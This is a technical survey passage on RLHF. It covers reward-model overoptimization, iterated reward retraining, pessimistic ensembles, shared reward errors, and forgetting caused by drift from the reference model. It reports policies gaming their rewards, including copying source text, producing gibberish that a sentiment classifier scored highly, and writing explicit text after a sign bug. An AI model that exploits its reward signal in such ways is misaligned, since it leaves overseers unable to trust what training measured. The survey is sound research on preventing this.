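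In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used RLOO, an algorithm without a critic, with PPO-style clipping, and replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Runs with the bonus overoptimized quickly at a learning rate where runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, even a clipping range of 0.0001 did not prevent this. With a KL penalty, each update stayed small, even in runs where they weakened the penalty until the policy overoptimized. They conclude that "PPO is not the culprit" and attribute the overoptimization to the objective. However, they ran each setting only once, and an experiment without a critic cannot clear PPO's critic. The results also add to the doubts about a universal KL limit, because a divergence that did little harm to the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models came with severe overoptimization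 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Theoretical work supports this. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that when the preference data are fixed in advance, overoptimization makes both PPO and DPO need more data than the best possible method does.

Overoptimization therefore does not require PPO. Its main cause is an imperfect reward estimate, which any sufficiently strong optimizer can exploit. PPO still affects how quickly a run reaches its peak and how far past that peak it can go. Of these experiments, only those by Gao and colleagues tested PPO and another optimizer against the same reward models, and gold reward peaked higher with PPO.

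## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy moves

Overoptimization comes from responses that the reward model misjudges, so an obvious remedy is to have people label some of those responses and retrain the reward model on them. A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses in the reward model's training data. Each retraining makes it more accurate on the new responses, but also changes PPO's objective, and therefore which policy is best. The critic, which already lags behind the policy, then has to learn new values too.

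In the three-response example, about four in 1,000 pairs of different responses from the reference model contain the exploit, so labelers would rarely see it. For the best policy, the figure is about 95 at β = 2 and about 740 at β = 1. Labels on the policy's own responses therefore reveal the error quickly. Once the reward model scores the exploit correctly, the best policy at β = 1 almost never produces it. But PPO has to reach that policy from one that produces the exploit 39% of the time, with a critic that has learned to predict a high score for it.

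Retraining can also change the scale of the scores, which changes how much a given β restrains the policy. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing the reward model so that its scores on the reference model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### Labels collected during training

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels for a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. In the offline version, labelers saw only responses from the initial model. In the online version, they also rated responses from the current policy while PPO was running. For each label, they picked the best of four responses.

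Under the online schedule, labelers supplied an initial set of labels, then three quarters of the rest by halfway through PPO. The reward model trained once before PPO and 19 more times during it. Each time, it started from the pretrained language model with a new output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

The people who compared the two policies came from the same group that supplied the training labels, so the results measure how well each policy satisfied those labelers.

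| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for TL;DR, without explaining the difference. With either figure, online labels helped with summaries and made no real difference on the style tasks. The style tasks were easier for a reward model to learn, with 5,000 labels working about as well as 20,000. The continuations were also only 24 tokens long, and training kept the policy within about 10 nats of the reference model, so the reward model had less unfamiliar text to score.

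The summarization results are less certain than they look. On TL;DR, the policy trained with 60,000 online labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one trained with 30,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so results must vary widely between runs, and Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with human labelers.

### The smart copiers

Online labels did not produce the summaries the researchers wanted. The policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". In TL;DR summaries, 71% of sentences were copied whole from the source text, and in news summaries 98% were. The policies copied selectively. The news policy began its summary with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a preamble.

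Copying helps accuracy because a sentence lifted from an article usually remains true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. The copying policy had 26 accurate summaries on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail, while the original model had six on each. A policy that began with supervised training on human summaries copied much less, but had only 11 accurate summaries on TL;DR and 20 on CNN/Daily Mail.

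Accuracy does not fully explain why labelers preferred the copied summaries. They chose them over human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail, and they even preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. If so, retraining the reward model 19 times on labels from the same people could only reinforce that shortcut.

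The online setup made this harder to catch. To find careless workers, the labeling company mixed in questions that trusted labelers had already answered. Those questions used responses from the initial model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real ones as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a poor worker, some of their labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Drops in quality often went unnoticed until a run was over. On TL;DR, two researchers chose the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a hired labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

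Absolute ratings would not have solved the problem. An earlier version of the experiment used scores from 1 to 10, which drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new responses.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labels should be collected in batches. Labelers rate responses from the initial model, the reward model trains on these labels, and PPO runs to completion with the reward model frozen. Labelers then rate responses from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. PPO has a fixed objective within each round, researchers can check the labels between rounds, and a bug in one part of the system no longer makes the rest fail.

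### Weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues used a schedule of this kind with models of up to 52 billion parameters, training new reward models and policies roughly every week. Crowdworkers chatted with the best policy and chose between pairs of its responses. The team added these comparisons to the existing ones, then trained both the reward model and the policy anew instead of continuing from the previous round. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different stages of training, to collect a wider range of comparisons.

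Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A controlled experiment removed both advantages. One 52-billion-parameter policy used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used the same number, divided equally among responses from early models, best-of-n sampling and later RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This result supports labeling better and more recent responses, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the RLHF responses from that of the best-of-n responses.

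Retraining also made the next reward model's task harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on comparisons from early models, 70% on best-of-n comparisons and 67% on comparisons from RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart. A reward model can therefore improve from round to round and still be least accurate on the responses that PPO is about to optimize.

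### How much should repeated rounds gain?

The PPO formula that Gao and colleagues fitted leads to a prediction. One round that moves the policy a distance d = √KL gains d(a − b log d) in gold reward. Splitting the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each, gives

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term, b·d·log k, is the extra gain from retraining. With the earlier illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 0.4, and a total divergence of 20 nats, one round gains 1.8, two rounds gain 3.0 and four rounds gain 4.3. At a fixed total divergence, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Retraining also moves the peak to a higher divergence. If every round stops at its own peak, four rounds reach a gain of 7.2 at about 320 nats.

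The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. They also point out that the formula must fail when k is large enough, since it would otherwise imply an unlimited gain from infinitely many tiny rounds. Retraining does not affect the term with a, which they associate with ordinary noise in the reward model.

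Both assumptions are doubtful. A later reward model may have to distinguish between better responses, as in the weekly rounds, which could lower a or raise b. More labels could have the opposite effect. Distances add only when successive rounds move the policy in the same direction. If training against a new reward model undoes an exploit, the policy retraces some of the distance it covered in the previous round.

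### Testing repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most configurations used eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. The policy restarted from the supervised model each round, and by the fourth the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

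Results depended heavily on how each round used earlier data. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage comes from having four times as many labels by the last round. The first reward model had very few, and Gao's team had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons do little better than chance. But more data cannot be the whole explanation, because Wolf and colleagues also tested a version that sampled from all rounds but kept the amount of training data constant, and it still did much better than the first round.

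The policy's starting point mattered at least as much:

| Start of each new round | Result |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | Most reliable; improved with each round |
| Partway between the last round's starting point and its final policy | Improved on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover |
| Final policy of the last round | Average gold reward did not exceed zero in rounds three and four |

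Fresh labels can correct the reward model without fixing a policy that has overoptimized, because such a policy produces less varied responses. PPO then rarely samples the better alternatives, even if the new reward model would score them correctly.

These results do not support the predicted extra b·d·log k, although they are not a clean test. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the last one, which was the worst choice here. The best choice returns to the supervised model, so the distances do not add. The gain comes instead from a better curve at the same KL, which means that a or b has changed. However, Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, so their policies went well past the peak. Short rounds that stop before the peak might follow the prediction more closely.

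Repeated rounds of retraining the reward model are not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the new responses produces the same reward model. A theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model when, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally violates this condition. With their KL penalty coefficient β of 0.0001, a score difference of 0.001 changes the relative probability of two responses under the optimal policy by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 1.02 at β = 0.05. A stronger KL penalty therefore makes each round less sensitive to small changes in the reward model, but it also reduces how far the policy moves toward high scores.

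### Adapting the reward model without new labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but PPO training already produces responses from the current policy. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use these unlabeled responses to update the reward model. Their method, DIAL, is meant to make the reward model's internal representations (embeddings) of old and new responses similar, so that what it learned from the old labels also applies to the new responses.

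DIAL adds a second output to the reward model. This output learns to maximize the difference between the average scores of labeled and unlabeled responses, subject to a limit on how fast its score can change. That difference estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The reward model's main network learns embeddings that reduce this distance, while the usual loss keeps it accurate on the labeled comparisons.

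The method transferred preferences well between datasets. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test responses in Korean, Thai or Chinese. With only ten labeled examples from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabeled ones, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

Wu and Choudhury applied DIAL to RLHF by running it after every PPO epoch, with the current policy's responses as the unlabeled set. The policy had to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones, so the true reward was whether it made the right choice. Over three seeds, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out questions than with a frozen reward model. This is encouraging, but choosing whether to answer or refuse is far simpler than judging the quality of a long answer.

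DIAL can also go wrong when it achieves its objective. Suppose half the labeled responses are good and half are bad, and the policy has since learned to write only padded, bad answers. Matching the two sets of embeddings would place half of the padded answers among the good ones. Matching is the right goal only if the mix of good and bad responses stays about the same, but PPO is meant to change that mix. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the reward model may also align the embeddings through a shortcut without transferring the underlying preference, and that the adversarial training can be unstable.

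*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that passes the policy's last-layer activations for each response to the reward model. A small attention module in the reward model combines them with its own representation of the response. The weight on the policy's activations grows during training.

After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as preferred and rejected respectively. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores when the responses have become very similar. R2M updates only the attention module and the output layer, so it adds little overhead.

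The experiments used RLOO and GRPO, which have no critic, so they do not show how a reward model that changes at every step would affect PPO's critic. The table gives results for RLOO. The dialogue figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the summarization figures are win rates on TL;DR for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
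|---|---|---|
| No RL | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Output layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without training the new parts | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

In another dialogue test, replacing the policy's activations with random noise reduced the win rate to 25.4%, so the activations carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama runs. Dialogue responses were shorter than with the frozen model, so length exploitation is unlikely to explain the gain.

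Training a reward model on its own rankings remains risky. If an exploit gets the highest score, R2M labels it as the preferred response and learns to favor it more. The loss also falls whenever the gap between the two scores grows, and stretching the scores has the same effect on the best policy as lowering β. Huang and colleagues found that their policies did move further from the reference model than with a frozen reward model. Retraining only the output layer lowered summary quality from 75.3% to 66.9%, which shows that updating on self-generated labels can do worse than not updating at all.

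### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach keeps the reward models frozen and tries to detect where they are unreliable by comparing the scores that a group of them, called an ensemble, gives the same response. The scores should be similar where there is plenty of training data, but they may differ on unfamiliar responses because the models may make different errors. A pessimistic score lowers the reward when the ensemble's scores differ.

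*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below, for five reward models, show how these rules differ. In this example, the third rule subtracts half the variance.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
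|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit of one model | 8, 1, 0, −1, 2 | 2.0 | −1 | −3.0 |
| Exploit of all five | 8.0, 7.8, 8.2, 7.9, 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.99 |

Unlike the mean, both pessimistic rules can distinguish the good answer from a response that one reward model scores far too high. None of the three rules helps when every model makes the same mistake.

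In the main experiments, five 44-million-parameter reward models scored responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model served as the standard. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between human labelers. With best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the mean overoptimized when labels were noisy.

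Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model instead of an ensemble, this required β = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The pessimistic rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, close to the size of the policy.

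The flipped labels were random, so the experiments did not test a bias that all labelers share.

Running several large reward models at once also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a less demanding design, describes other alternatives, including ensembles that share one main network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights, and methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. The added weights gave better protection than separate output layers alone. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, neither the mean score nor averaged weights clearly beat using the latest reward model. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or lowest score came close to retraining on all the data.

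### Errors that every reward model shares

Members of an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles protect better against exploitation when their members were pretrained separately with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differ. Both kinds outperformed single reward models, but the policy still found several exploits that worked on every member.

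Adding members does little against errors of this kind. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the number of independent reward models that would reduce error as much as an ensemble of J members whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more members can never raise this number above 1/ρ, or 2 in this case. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the optimized policy. If the members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value as the number of members J grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√J. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best under their biased average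 reward.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. Each score is the response's true quality plus the model's error, so raising the true quality of some responses by any amount and lowering every model's error on them by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. If five reward models all rate confident answers highly, we cannot tell from the scores whether those answers are better or all five models overrate them. Settling the question requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

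Errors shared by the ensemble's members do more harm as optimization increases. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab bound how much, on average, the ensemble overrates the selected response. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the bound is √(2v log n), where v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. Selecting from 10,000 responses instead of 10 doubles the square-root term. Their result extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each adaptation. PPO does not guarantee this, because it moves the policy toward whatever the ensemble has overrated so far.

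Measuring a shared error is difficult too, because the standard used to measure it is usually imperfect. If developers compare an ensemble with one stronger judge, that judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble's members, so the ensemble appears worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that developers can remove this distortion by using two judges with independent errors. They estimate the members' errors against each judge separately, then take the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Because the method depends on that independence, Afrin and Shihab recommend combining different kinds of evidence, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

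## What is lost when the policy moves away from the reference model

PPO can make a policy worse at some tasks even when the reward model makes no mistakes. Training changes weights that the policy uses for everything, but the reward covers only its responses to the training prompts. A policy that learns to write friendlier emails may get worse at translation, and the reward will not reflect the loss unless some of the prompts ask for translations.

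Reference drift is the movement of the policy away from the reference model. The usual measure is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the training prompts. It measures how much the probabilities have changed, but not whether the change is good or bad. Damage is a decline in some ability, so detecting it requires testing that ability.

### Distance is not damage

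Suppose the policy learns to open every answer with a sentence that the reference model would use once in a million answers. The policy's divergence from the reference model is then at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, even if the rest of each answer is as good as before.

The policy can also lose an ability while its average KL divergence from the reference model barely changes. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are translation requests, and the reference model answers 95% of them correctly but the policy only 5%. This drop in accuracy adds about 2.65 nats to the divergence on those prompts, but only about 0.03 nats to the average over all training prompts. If none of the training prompts are translation requests, the drop adds nothing to the average.

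The direction of the divergence also affects how much it reflects lost responses. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over responses the policy generates, so those it now rarely generates count little, whereas they count heavily in KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses. The table shows both divergences for a reference model that uses four phrasings equally often and a policy that now favors one.

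| Policy's probabilities | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% for one phrasing, 1% for each of the others | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| 99.97% for one phrasing, 0.01% for each of the others | 1.38 | 5.52 |

The usual measure can never exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, in this example, however rare the other three phrasings become.

A policy that drifts from the reference model can lose its fluency, its knowledge and skills, its ability to follow instructions, or the variety of its responses. It can lose one of these and keep the others.

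### Fluency

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied this problem before RLHF was used for chatbots. One model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Reinforcement learning rewarded the pair for the quality of the German. The German improved, but the English drifted away from normal English because the reward depended on it only through the final translation. A constraint from a language model kept the English grammatical but did not tie the words to their usual meanings. Adding a second constraint, which linked the English to images, worked best.

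Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train a language model to continue stories in a positive tone, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and removed the KL penalty. The policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end. The classifier gave the policy's output an average score of about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

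The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, so it had never learned how to treat strings of unrelated words. It was the whole objective in this experiment, so the policy succeeded at the task as specified, but the specification was incomplete. Ziegler and colleagues explain that in their style tasks they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

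They also tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The outputs then differed a little from one another but were still gibberish, and most contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The definition of KL divergence explains why the bonus was not enough:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y|x).

The KL penalty therefore includes an entropy bonus, plus a term that favors text the reference model considers likely. Only that term protects fluency.

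Text can be fluent and still have terrible content. During the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the text natural. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the sign reversed, the policy learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after the run had finished.

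Reasoning models have a milder version of the same problem. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) from a pretrained model with GRPO, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The model's reasoning became hard to read and often mixed languages. Like the English messages between the two translators, the reasoning affected the reward only through the result. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. The model then mixed languages less, but DeepSeek reported a slight drop in performance. The drop might mean that switching languages sometimes helped the model reason, or just that optimizing two goals is harder than optimizing one.

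### Knowledge and skill

After PPO, the InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. They compared the models with the pretrained model, so some of the losses may have come from supervised fine-tuning before PPO. Zheng and colleagues also saw language understanding decline after PPO in tests on Chinese exam questions.

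Training can weaken abilities such as reading comprehension without lowering the reward, because the training prompts rarely test them. Customers of OpenAI's API mostly asked for things like brainstorming, rewriting and open-ended text, so an update that improved those answers could also make the model worse at reading comprehension.

The remedy, called PPO-ptx, continues some of the original pretraining during PPO. It maximizes

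average of R(x,y) + c × average of log π(z),

where R(x,y) is the usual penalized reward, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and c sets the weight of the added term. Ouyang and colleagues used c = 27.8 and drew eight times as many pretraining examples as RL responses. For each minibatch, the training program computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient and adds them together.

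PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all of these benchmarks. The models did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace training on pretraining text. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL coefficient β to 2.0, 100 times its usual value, did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it greatly reduced the reward. The KL penalty constrains the policy only on its own responses to the RL prompts. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of contexts, so its gradient can protect abilities that aren't needed to answer those prompts.

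### Why RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Recent experiments suggest that RL is less destructive than the alignment tax might imply. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following.

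With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply for mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The same difference appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting in an experiment small enough to run to completion many times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained in a quadratic fit.

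| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_0‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π_0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Here π_0 is the model before the new training. The direction of KL that gives more weight to responses the model has abandoned predicts forgetting best, though the usual direction does nearly as well. Models trained with either method forgot about the same amount at a given divergence.

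The figure of 0.96 comes from this toy network. For the language models R² was 0.71, which leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this unexplained variation to noise in their estimates. They say that nobody yet knows why a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge. The relationship is useful because developers can measure the divergence without testing every old skill, but they cannot use it to identify which skill is at risk.

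#### Why the shift is smaller

Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, to which the initial model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The other 0.6 goes to wrong responses. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct responses gives perfect accuracy. It also preserves the 3:1 ratio, so the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and KL(π‖π_0) is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. No other policy with perfect accuracy is closer to the initial model. In supervised fine-tuning, the ratio depends on the training examples. If they contained only the less likely response, the model would end up with the same accuracy but a KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

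Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the closest policy that always succeeds. The conditions include a reward that is either 0 or 1 and a convex set of possible policies, meaning any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. The policies a neural network can represent do not generally form such a set, so the theorem supports the explanation without guaranteeing the result for a language model.

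Experiments in the toy setting support this. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, and supervised training on an RL-trained model's output matched RL. Forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, not on the training algorithm.

Lai and colleagues (2025) had proposed that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task by crossing the two factors:

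| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses from another source | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods that used the policy's own responses behaved alike and forgot less than the other two. Removing the wrong answers made little difference.

#### A second explanation in terms of KL

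In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested it on the other tasks as well as on mathematics problems and two safety datasets.

The result seems to contradict a standard argument that RL should cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(π*‖π), where π* is the ideal policy, so it penalizes the policy for missing anything that π* would write. RL minimizes KL(π‖π*), which lets the policy cover only one part of π*. Lambert attributes the difference to the source of the samples, which come from the target distribution in supervised fine-tuning and from the policy itself in RL.

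Chen and colleagues show that the argument depends on the shape of the policy. They modeled π* as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and measured forgetting and learning by how much the policy overlapped with each.

If the policy is a single bell curve over the old knowledge, it has to move away from that knowledge to learn the new task. When its overlap with the new task's curve had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under the supervised objective and 0.70 under RL. RL caused more forgetting in this case, as the standard argument predicts.

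If the policy already has two curves, RL can move one of them to fit the new task and leave the other almost unchanged. The supervised objective moves probability from the old curve to the new one, which reduces the overlap with old knowledge by 0.12 for the same gain. The two-curve version is probably closer to practice, because a pretrained language model can already do many things.

The KL penalty was not the main reason RL caused less forgetting. GRPO had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

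#### Fresh responses matter

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from the initial model. This caused much more forgetting than RL did for a similar gain. The result is surprising because, by the calculation above, keeping only the initial model's correct responses gives exactly the perfectly accurate policy closest to the initial model, so a model that learned that distribution should forget very little.

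The likely reason is that a training set holds only a few responses to each prompt. Repeated passes teach the model those particular responses rather than the distribution they came from. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch greatly reduced forgetting, even though the data were still slightly out of date. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even after more epochs.

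### A learned reward offers less protection

Both sets of experiments used GRPO and rewards of 0 or 1. Because such a reward gives every correct response the same score, RL can pick the solution closest to the initial model. A learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score.

In the earlier example, suppose a reward model gives the more likely of the two correct responses a reward of 1.0 and the other 1.2. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the second response and is 2.30 nats from the initial model, the same distance as with the worst supervised labels. With β = 0.05, the 0.2 difference in reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by e^4, or about 55. The initial ratio of 3:1 in favor of the first response becomes about 18:1 in favor of the second, even though a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise in the reward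 model.

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, PPO trained the policy on its own responses throughout, but the policy still ended up writing gibberish instead of sentences. This is direct evidence that fresh samples are not enough to prevent such a failure. Sampling from the current policy makes each update start from what the policy already does, but over a long run the updates can still change the policy in whatever way raises the reward.

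The two lines of evidence are therefore compatible. RL with checkable answers forgets less than supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, while a policy trained with PPO on a learned reward can keep moving away from the reference model as long as some change in wording raises the score. Extending the first result to RLHF would require comparing supervised fine-tuning with PPO on a learned reward at equal gains in true quality, and no experiment described here does that.

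### Instruction following

A model follows instructions if it meets the conditions in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required format. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution that ignores the word limit. A learned reward model may detect the violation, but one with a strong length bias can still score a good 300-word answer above the 100-word answer the user asked for.

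The evidence on RL is mixed. Both forgetting studies included IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, among their old tasks, and neither found a noticeable average decline on these tasks after RL. But an average can hide a loss on one benchmark, and the runs by Chen and colleagues lasted only two epochs.

Longer training for reasoning seems to do more harm. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu and colleagues tested whether reasoning models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models that reasoned better often followed instructions less well. Both RL for reasoning and training on long worked solutions often weakened instruction following, particularly as responses grew longer. Simple interventions restored some instruction following but lowered reasoning performance.

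One possible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning puts thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. In that case, the model may still be able to follow instructions but do so less reliably, which is a different problem from forgetting how. Adding instructions with checkable conditions to the training prompts would address either problem, because the reward would depend on following them.

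### Variety

The reward model scores each response separately, so the reward has no term for variety. If two responses both earn 1, a policy earns an average of 1 whether it alternates between them or always gives the same one. If one earns slightly more, always giving that one maximizes the average reward. In pattern collapse, the policy converges on a narrow set of response forms that the reward model scores highly.

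In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that, compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with PPO made a summarization model better on unfamiliar inputs but substantially reduced the variety of its responses. The loss of variety was clearest when they sampled several responses to the same prompt.

Less variety can also reduce the number of problems a model solves over repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts. On average, it solves 10% of the problems with one attempt at each and 99.9% with 64. After training, it always solves one problem and never the other, so it solves 50% however many attempts it gets. Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained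 with checkable rewards solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but fewer when both were allowed many attempts.

#### How equally good responses disappear

In the idealized calculation, RL preserves the ratio between two equally good responses, so it should not make the policy favor one over the other. A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how it can. If a behavior appears in a fraction f of responses and has a mean advantage A, its log-weight in the policy grows in each GRPO batch by

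k × f × A,

where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The growth depends on how common the behavior already is, because a common behavior appears in more samples and so receives more updates.

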